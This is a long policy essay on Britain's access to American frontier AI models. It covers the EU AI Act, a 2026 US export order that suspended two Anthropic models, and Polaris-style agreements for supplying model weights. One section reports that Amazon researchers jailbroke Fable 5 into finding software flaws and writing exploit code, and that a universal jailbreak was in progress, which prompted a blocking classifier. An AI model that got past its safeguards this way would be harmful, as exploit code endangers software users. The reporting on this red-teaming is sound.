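The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory, because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly meets that demand. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to show that it complies with the law, or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts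 to carry out the evaluation.

A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

AISI has no comparable power, but the European one is limited. The Act does not require companies to get the Commission's approval before a release, so it does not guarantee the early access that AISI has had. It also applies only to models on the European market, so a company can avoid it by not selling there. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. The Commission might still have had grounds to examine it, because the publicly available Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model, but Anthropic could have argued that the two versions were different products.

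Britain had gained better access through goodwill than Europe had through law or negotiation. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April and was testing Mythos 5 by July. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not receive Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on these models, so this was not a test of the Commission's new powers. The comparison does suggest that a cooperative company will give a trusted tester more than a regulator could quickly get from a reluctant one, although the law matters most when the company or its government stops cooperating.

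Britain could pass a similar law, but its smaller market would give it less bargaining power. A company that disliked the terms could launch in Britain late or not at all. The American administration suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal partly over Britain's online safety rules, and it might well object to compulsory testing too.

### Why a tester has less leverage than a warhead maker

Britain owned the warheads for its Polaris missiles, which were useless without them. AISI's position is much weaker, because a company can release a model without involving it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The model works just as well, though the company loses some useful advice and perhaps some public trust.

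Britain's warhead was indispensable only to the British force. The US Navy had warheads of its own, so Britain gained no hold over the American force either. Britain could give AISI a similar position at home by barring government departments from using a frontier model until the institute has tested it. That would not need American consent, and Britain would decide whether to use the model, as it does with Trident.

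AISI's skills and test environments would also stay in Britain if an American supplier left. The institute could run The Last Ones on an open-weight model or on Lumen Sovereign, and could adapt any filters it had built for one model to another. In that respect testing does resemble the warhead programme, which preserved British expertise between one American missile and the next.

A strict testing rule would mainly harm Britain. Butcher reports that the government plans to use frontier AI to protect Whitehall departments from cyberattacks. If a supplier refused to let AISI test its newest model, those departments would have to use an older one while attackers moved on to better models. The supplier would lose one government's business, which would probably do it little harm.

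## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Britain lost the use of two models after a US government order in June 2026, three months before AISI's exclusion denied it an early look at one. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that Tuesday. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The suspension is the clearest example so far of what happens to allied users when the supplier's own government intervenes.

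### The order and the reason for it

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, late evening in London, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

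Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut out Americans too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

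Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House first.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the flaws minor. When it repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models on evidence like this, no frontier company could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

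Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can check its claim about what weaker models can do, since some of those models are on sale to the public. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after Anthropic improved them. The government's general worry was still reasonable, since AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch. But the Amazon report seems a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown.

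The two sides settled the matter partly through a new classifier that Anthropic trained. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American export controls usually work from published lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau can send to one company instead in urgent cases to impose a licence requirement immediately, in private and without public consultation.

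Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the licence requirement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used both to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, including British civil servants, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

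It is doubtful that sending a question to a hosted model and reading the answer counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules cover the release of technology or source code to a foreigner, even within the United States. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The Bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

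The department could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and wrote in Lawfare that the order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department withdrew it a week later.

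None of these arguments would much help an ally that wanted the weights themselves. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. So the more closely an AI arrangement resembles Polaris, the stronger Washington's legal right to forbid delivery of the weights, although it would have far less practical power to reverse a delivery already made.

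### How access returned

Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. These were all in the United States and concerned with critical infrastructure, and there were about 100 of them according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

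He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The department said it might reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

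By then OpenAI was also holding back a model. It had planned a full launch of GPT-5.6, but at the administration's request it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) gives their number as about twenty. The Commerce Department cleared the model on 8 July after further tests, and OpenAI released it to the public the next day. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default".

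| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 to 8 July | The public | US organisations, with talks on foreign partners | About 20 partners |
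| From 9 July | The public | Approved partners | The public |

The OpenAI delay did not take away anything Britain already had, and British customers got GPT-5.6 on the same day as everyone else. But the delay came from a request, so there was no order to challenge in court.

Mythos 5 returned to allies more slowly than the headlines about lifted controls implied. Anthropic supplies it through Project Glasswing, which gives organisations early access to Mythos models to find and repair flaws in important software. Foreign defenders were involved in the programme before the suspension, and according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban shut out people including cyber defenders from international partners.

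In June Anthropic also announced an expansion across more than 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes 150 additional organisations, while The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* gives about 150 as the total. On 30 June the controls were gone, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing the foreign partners with the government. The next day the European Commission said it hoped to gain access through Glasswing and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to use in the meantime.

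### Hours for Fable, months for Trident

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 less than seven hours after the order arrived, assuming the midnight R Street reports was Washington time. The Trident Commission thought the British deterrent would last months without American help. Even if that meant only three months, the deterrent would last more than 300 times as long as access to the hosted model did. Other estimates for Trident run to years.

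The length of the interruption also matters. If the United States had stopped servicing Trident missiles for the same 18 days, about 1 per cent of them would have passed their service date, assuming the five-year service interval used earlier. The submarine on patrol would have been unaffected.

Britain's loss in June was nevertheless modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. Organisations whose software switched automatically to the newest model were most at risk of disruption. Greenberg Traurig pointed out this danger to its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An order covering every Anthropic model, or every American one, would have been far worse, and hosted access would not have delayed its effect.

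### What a local copy would have changed

A copy of the weights on an isolated network in Britain would have remained usable, and nobody would have had to separate British users from American ones at a few hours' notice.

Hosting the model in a British data centre would not have guaranteed access to it. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1 per cent. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software, and the paper warns that these companies or their governments could disable the servers from abroad.

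Local deployment would have made little difference in June 2026. To keep Fable 5 through the suspension, a British ministry would have had to receive and install the weights within three days of the launch. It would more likely have been running an older model, perhaps Opus 4.8, which hosted customers never lost. Local deployment would help more against a broader order, or one that arrives after a model has been in use for a year.

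Even a ministry that had the weights would have been cut off from other things:

- **Updates.** Anthropic's improved classifier was a product of the suspension. Sending it to Britain while the order was in force would probably have been another export, so the British copy would have kept the weakness that caused the trouble.
- **Support.** American law defines controlled technology to include information necessary for using an item. An Anthropic engineer who helped British staff with a fault might have needed a licence for the conversation.
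- **Permission to pass it on.** The order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. Had the ministry wanted to give its copy to BT or a hospital trust, it might have needed American consent.

Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic, so it would not by itself have required a British ministry to stop using a copy it already held. The department could have sent a second letter, which a ministry might have ignored. A British bank with a branch in New York would have been much more careful, because the United States can punish companies that do business there. Holding a copy therefore protects a government better than it protects the firms that run much of a country's critical infrastructure.

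### The response in Parliament

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was finishing a report on science diplomacy when the suspension began. Its inquiry, which started in April 2025, had concentrated on health, quantum technology and space, but the Anthropic order gave it a timely example. The committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for important technologies.

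The committee mainly criticised the idea of sovereignty as leverage, which holds that a country can do without some parts of a technology if it owns others that its partners need. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee used both the Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 restrictions to show that this approach is weak. The criticism is fair in these two cases. AISI had spent weeks helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and there is no sign that Britain received an exemption or even a warning as a result.

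Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, told the Commons on 9 July that the order was a "watershed moment" and proved that "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). She wanted ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the dependencies that matter most and use the answers to guide what the state buys.

The government had declined, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities it wanted to own. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* reports that the committee thought this secrecy was probably hiding nothing from Russia or China while leaving British companies uninformed.

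Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had told the committee the previous day that a £500 million sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware were ways to gain "greater leverage and sovereign control" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Onwurah says Kendall also named frontier models, chips and computing capacity as areas where she would like Britain to have sovereign capability. Those sums could support useful companies, but competing with the leading American developers would cost far more.

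Other parts of the government showed the same tension that week. The National Cyber Security Centre published a plan for a "sovereign" AI cyber defence called Cyber Shield, but conceded that it could build it only in partnership with frontier AI companies. The Government Digital Service, which sets technology standards for departments, asked cloud companies for systems that would keep working when international connections were limited. Such systems would help if a cable were cut, but they would help with an American order only if the model also ran locally.

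### The Surrey proposals

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey discuss remedies in more detail in a preprint on critical infrastructure, summarised in the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They think a mid-sized country has almost no chance of matching American and Chinese models. They propose that Britain run frontier models locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want national risk registers and procurement terms to cover the loss of access.

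The two main proposals depend on each other. If handing over weights is an export, Britain would need Washington's approval before it could deploy an American model locally. A guarantee that covered only hosted access would still leave Washington able to cut that access off.

Woodward and Rogoyski also see a problem with using open-weight models as a reserve. The strongest ones are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked allies to do the same, one government would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback. They also argue that a pound spent fixing unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services currently protects infrastructure better than a pound spent training an advanced model, because recorded AI attacks have mostly exploited those weaknesses.

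The possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS was enough to make Europe pay for its own satellite navigation network, Galileo. Frontier AI would be much harder to duplicate, but unexplained restrictions give allies a reason to try.

### Incidental victims or targets of policy

Allied governments mostly complained about being left out of the decision. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed. Before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the US senator Jeanne Shaheen said she was going partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models. The summit's formal agenda barely covered the issue. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said this was because allies avoid formally discussing subjects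 on which they disagree.

Axios interpreted the restrictions as part of a transactional policy towards allies, in which the United States uses models and chips to exert influence. President Trump had told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which fits this interpretation. So does the September request that kept new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

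The evidence from June suggests that the suspension was not an instrument of alliance policy. Lutnick's order deliberately covered Anthropic's foreign staff and in practice shut out Americans too, and its legal basis concerned Chinese and Russian intelligence. Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by other departments, and that such letters need no formal approval from State or Defense, the two departments that manage alliances. An instrument of alliance policy also needs a demand. Washington suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal over specific British taxes and rules, but no public account shows that it asked Britain for anything in return for Fable 5.

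Most likely, an administration alarmed by the models' hacking ability was improvising a way to control their release and gave little thought to allies until they objected. An earlier dispute with Anthropic may explain why a disagreement over one jailbreak escalated so quickly. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the measures against the company looked like punishment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?*. But that dispute does not explain why OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel, had to delay GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

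A country that depends on the models may be worse off overlooked than targeted. Britain could bargain with an American government that wanted something from it, but officials wrote the letter without considering Britain, which left it no chance to bargain beforehand. Britain had been in that position once before, over Skybolt, but came away with a treaty for Polaris. In July 2026 it got Fable 5 back on the same commercial terms as any other customer, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again.

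## What a supply agreement for model weights would have to say

The Polaris Sales Agreement, the treaty Britain obtained after Skybolt, has sixteen articles, most of them about deliveries, spare parts and payment. An agreement to supply the weights of an American model would have to settle many of the same matters. The table lists the agreement's main provisions, as the UK Government published them in 1963, with the closest AI equivalent of each.

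| Polaris provision | AI equivalent | Could the parties write it? | Could anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles "less warheads"; Britain adds warheads and submarines (Articles I, III, V) | Base-model weights; Britain adds fine-tuning, safeguards and data centres | Yes, once they agree at what stage of training the supplied part ends | Yes, Britain can test what arrives |
| Types and quantities that Britain requires over time (III) | New models on request | Only if the company agrees | Barely; Britain could only complain about a model that never came |
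| Blueprints, spares, training and engineering help (III) | Documentation, software to run the model, operator training, help from the supplier's engineers | Yes | Partly; Britain can stock software and manuals, but not engineers |
| Both sides share later developments (IV) | Updates to the base model, in both directions | Yes, if the text separates an update from a new model | Weakly |
| Same contracts, standards and inspections as for the US Navy (VI, VII) | The same weights that the American government uses, with the same test results | Yes | Fairly well, by comparing copies |
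| Britain covers the United States against unusually hazardous risks (VIII) | Britain covers the supplier against claims over the British version | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy equal to American secrecy (XIV) | An agreed security standard for the weights | Yes | Only if Britain lets inspectors in |
| No transfer to others without American consent (XIV) | No copies outside named British bodies | Yes | Poorly, because a copy leaves nothing missing |
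| No article on duration or termination | A notice period, and a right to keep using delivered weights | Yes | The right to keep using them, yes; the notice period, no |

### The clauses that made Polaris dependable

Article III was generous in requiring the United States to supply missiles in whatever types and quantities Britain "may from time to time require", leaving officials to agree only the configurations and delivery dates. But it covered only Polaris, so Britain had to negotiate again for Trident. An AI agreement that named a single model would have the same limitation. One that promised the supplier's "most capable model" would lead to disputes over whether it covered models that the company had trained but decided not to sell.

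Article VI was probably worth more to Britain in practice. It put British orders into the US Navy's contracts on the same terms. The factories built both countries' missiles to the same documents on the same production lines, so anyone in Washington who wanted to give Britain worse missiles would have had to organise separate production. Weakening one customer's copy of a model is much easier, as Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 suggest.

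An AI agreement could promise Britain the same weights that the American armed forces use. Each government would compute a checksum of its own copy, and matching results would show that the files were identical. This would not reveal what was in them, but an American agency could not plant a flaw in the British copy without also putting it in the American one.

Both countries had to share later developments, but only for the kinds of equipment that the United States supplied, which excluded the British warhead. Under a similar rule for model weights, Britain would share improvements to the base model but keep its fine-tuning to itself. The two are hard to separate when fine-tuning alters the supplied weights, but Britain could do its secret work in adapters and keep those.

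Article I also made the sale subject to the Nassau understandings, including the exception for supreme national interests. American AI companies also have rules on how their models are used, and some object to particular military uses. An agreement could borrow the Nassau formula, so that Britain followed the supplier's rules unless its government decided that supreme national interests required otherwise. Some companies would refuse to sell on those terms.

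The treaty has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving. It mentions termination only when Britain cancels an order and has to pay the costs. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave, and it must give a year's notice. The United States has never ratified that convention, and even if it had, no court could make a president deliver missiles.

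The most important clause would give Britain the right to keep running and altering any weights it has already received. Google's standard terms provide the opposite. Britain would not need a court to enforce this right, because it would already have the weights.

Escrow, a common arrangement in software sales, would be a weaker substitute. The supplier would leave a copy with a third party, who would release it to the customer if support stopped. If the third party held both the weights and the keys in Britain, a later order from Washington to the supplier could not stop their release. But placing them there would probably count as an export, so Washington could forbid it at the start.

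### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

The United States once published a rule for sending closed weights to allies, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips, with new controls on certain model weights.

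The weights control applied only to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times the estimate given earlier for Qwen3-32B. Exporting their weights to most of the world would have required a licence, but a licence exception covered deliveries to organisations headquartered in 18 close allies, including Britain.

An American company could therefore have sent its best weights to a British one without applying for permission. But the exception did not oblige any company to sell, and Britain had no say in how long it lasted. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments about the wider rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department removed most of it, including the export classification for weights.

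The repeal makes delivery to Britain easier on paper. Most exports to Britain need no licence unless the item is on a control list or the department has ordered otherwise, and without the classification, weights appear to be on no such list. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable cites the lack of a classification as a reason the department could not easily have used the list in June. A company could therefore probably supply Britain until the department sent a letter telling it to stop, which is a poor basis for a long-term agreement.

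The courts might limit such letters. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech under the American constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are. A free-speech claim could help a company that wanted to publish its weights or send them abroad, but a lawsuit might take years.

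The United States already attaches conditions to advanced chips, and these resemble the Polaris limits on transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre that will provide computing power equivalent to more than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers a later change of use, even by an owner who was not party to the original sale. British data centres that rent out American chips would therefore have to monitor who their customers are.

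### No published rule for sharing models

The White House's voluntary testing framework may address allies, but the administration has kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" that receive models early, and that Britain did not respond to questions about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

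Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the president now controls the release of frontier models without clear authority from Congress. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the June executive order to impose mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

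If they are right, an American promise to approve deliveries to Britain would depend on powers that a court might not recognise and rules that Britain has not seen. Congress could make the promise more secure by passing an exemption for named allies.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government has a programme for selling AI to allies, but it offers them very little security of supply. It began with an executive order directing the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer five layers together: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

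The department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). It chose the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026 (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then it had changed "AI" in the programme's name to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". A further phase opened on 30 November and lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

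American diplomats will present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a menu. The companies may get faster export reviews and referrals for federal finance, but the call for proposals doesn't guarantee them a licence or a loan, and it promises the buyers nothing. Salesforce's package, for example, runs Salesforce's models and other companies' models on Salesforce's cloud, so a British customer would be buying hosted access, which it can already buy.

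Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. So far, the options offered to Britain look more like those deals.

The ownership rules allow one arrangement that somewhat resembles Polaris. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of any company whose model is in a package. In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the model for a package sold in its home country. A British developer could then provide the model while American companies provided the chips. The commerce secretary would have to find that this advanced the American national interest.

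Open-weight models from China seem to be excluded, whoever adapts them. That would rule out Singapore's Qwen-based models and Cosine's Lumen Outpost.

### Belfield's allied project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI, in which allies would receive the weights themselves (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). He briefly mentions Polaris and Trident as precedents, but his main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received technology, contracts and aircraft according to the share of the cost they paid.

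The AI version would develop in stages:

1. The United States and other democracies agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The project builds a computing cluster in the United States, where American security agencies protect it, and trains a frontier model.
3. Members either use the model over a network or have the weights transferred securely to licensed bodies, which may be companies or public agencies.
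4. Each licensed body fine-tunes the model for particular uses and offers hosted access within its own country.
5. Inspectors check that nobody copies the weights, passes them on or fine-tunes the model to give it certain dangerous abilities. Belfield suggests a new International AI Agency for this job.
6. If the pilot succeeds, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger model, and private developers eventually join.

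The licensed bodies would have much the same role as Britain does under Polaris. Belfield compares them to nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant, under international inspection.

That comparison is least convincing when applied to inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but to catch someone copying a model they would have to monitor the machines that hold it, including every outgoing connection and removable drive, as well as everyone with administrative access.

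To detect dangerous fine-tuning, the United States would also have to see the training data or test each new version. Britain might accept that for a health service model, but probably not for one trained on the Royal Navy's sonar recordings. The Polaris treaty gave the United States no right to inspect British warheads or submarines.

Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield discusses chips that would slow down or stop unless they kept receiving a signed certificate from another party. This is meant to make smuggled chips useless. But if a British licensed body ran its model on such chips, whoever issued the certificates could switch the model off. A supply agreement would have to exclude this feature or let Britain issue its own certificates.

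Members would have limited influence over the project. Belfield considers various voting systems, but expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. A country that left would presumably get no more models. The proposal does not cover whether it could keep using the weights it already had, and a clause settling this would be the most important one for Britain.

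Belfield ranks the allied project against purely private and purely national ones on seven criteria. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two others, second for security and last for feasibility. The low ranking for feasibility still seems right, since private companies continue to train the leading American models separately.

### What security Britain would have to prove

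The Polaris treaty required Britain to give American secrets "substantially the same degree of protection" as the United States did. The usual scale for the security of model weights is the five levels set out in a 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues. As Belfield summarises it, a developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against determined states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3.

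A promise of equal protection would therefore have been easy for Britain to keep at the time, and of little use to Washington. The United States would more likely insist on level 4 or 5 whatever its own companies did, because anyone who stole the British copy would have the American model. It would also want proof of that security before delivery. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once someone publishes them, so no penalty after a leak could restore that control.

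Belfield, drawing on existing government facilities, writes that staff at the higher levels would go through intrusive vetting of their finances and private lives, and might need permission to travel. They would work in windowless rooms without their phones or ordinary office software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the American government's own framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses each model, and a foreign recipient could expect to do at least as much.

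A slow connection is one of the most useful precautions, because it lengthens the time needed to copy a model out of a building. A model of one terabyte would take about 13 minutes to copy over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days over one of 1 megabit per second. The slower link could still carry answers to about 600 people at once, if each received 200 characters a second. A thief could shorten the 93 days by compressing the weights, but guards would still have plenty of time to notice unusual traffic. Guards would also have to search people leaving the building, since someone could carry the weights out on a drive.

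Britain could also meet the standard at a single site and let other departments use the model over a secure network. The weights would stay in one place, as they do under hosted access, but a British body would host them.

Decades of handling American missile documents and shared intelligence would count in Britain's favour. But American officials may remember Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen whom Belfield considers perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July would not help either, although it involved the model's behaviour and not the theft of its weights.

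### Compute for access and Britain's other offers

In 1963 Britain paid mainly in money, including the 5 per cent surcharge for research and development. That formula would make little sense for weights, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and nearly all the expense is in development. The parties would have to negotiate a share of the development cost instead. Five per cent of a $10 billion training run, for instance, would be $500 million.

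Britain could also offer land and electricity. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence propose "compute for access" deals, under which Britain would host American companies' data centres on favourable terms in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They address the idea to the AI Taskforce that Andy Burnham's government has set up under Lord Vallance. They argue that American developers are short of sites, power and public tolerance for new data centres. If Washington restricted supply again, companies with money invested in Britain would have a reason to lobby against it.

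One weakness of the proposal is that Britain is not a particularly attractive place to build data centres, as Stargate UK and Loughton have shown. Coleman and Lawrence themselves cite a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in America, mostly because a grid connection takes ten months longer. The taskforce would have to fix this before it had much to trade.

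The other weakness is that the guarantee would come from a company, which could not lawfully honour it if the American government ordered otherwise. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to oppose the June directive, and it still switched off its models within hours. British data centres would give the company more reason to lobby against an order and might shorten an interruption, but they would not prevent one.

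Britain has traded hosting for weapons before. In 1960 Macmillan agreed to let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, at about the time President Eisenhower agreed to supply Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt two years later but kept the base until 1992. Hosting the base hadn't secured the missile, though it gave Macmillan an argument when he sought a replacement at Nassau.

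In a tougher version of compute for access, Britain could ask for more than a promise by making cheap power and fast planning approval conditional on the company leaving a usable copy of its model at the site. British operators could then run the model if the company had to withdraw. Washington would have to allow this in advance, and companies might prefer to build elsewhere. Coleman and Lawrence suggest a less demanding safeguard, which is to have enough computing capacity under British control to keep critical services running on open-source models if foreign models become unavailable.

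They consider safety expertise Britain's main source of leverage, but acknowledge that the June controls cut off AISI too. They would extend that expertise to technology for verifying a possible agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each side would need to know that the other was not secretly training new models, and British companies might supply the equipment to check. This could be valuable to Washington if there were an agreement, but for now the offer is speculative.

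Allies would have more to bargain with if they acted together. Belfield notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while Britain and Canada can contribute skilled researchers and close intelligence ties. In theory these countries could withhold their contributions and start their own project. Belfield doubts they would, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence.

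### Promising something that a private company owns

Private companies built Polaris too, but the US Navy paid for it and needed it for its own submarines. This let the American government promise Britain a share of what it was already buying. But where the government did not control the rights to a design, the treaty committed it only to use its "best endeavors" to help Britain obtain them on fair terms. Britain had stronger rights where it paid for development work to meet its own requirements, because Article XII gave it a royalty-free, irrevocable licence to use the resulting inventions for government purposes.

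The leading AI companies pay for their own training, own the weights and sell to the American government as one customer among many. Washington has shown that it can stop them from supplying an ally, but forcing them to supply one would be much harder. Belfield identifies the Defense Production Act as the main law it might use. That act mostly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which helps when a company already sells the product. A company that had never handed its weights to anyone could argue that it doesn't sell them and so has no orders to reprioritise.

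The American government could more easily promise not to block deliveries. It could agree to allow them to named British bodies, give a year's notice of any change and make no claim on weights already delivered. Britain would then need a separate contract with the developer to supply the model, and the developer might later fail, be sold or stop developing models.

Washington could come closer to the Polaris arrangement by buying a model first. If the Pentagon paid for the right to hold the model and pass it to allies, Britain could receive its copy under the same contract, and the American armed forces would have their own reasons to keep the supplier in business. This would work only while the government and the supplier were on good terms, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows how badly that relationship can deteriorate. The company would also have to trust two governments with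 its most valuable property, and would charge more for taking that risk.

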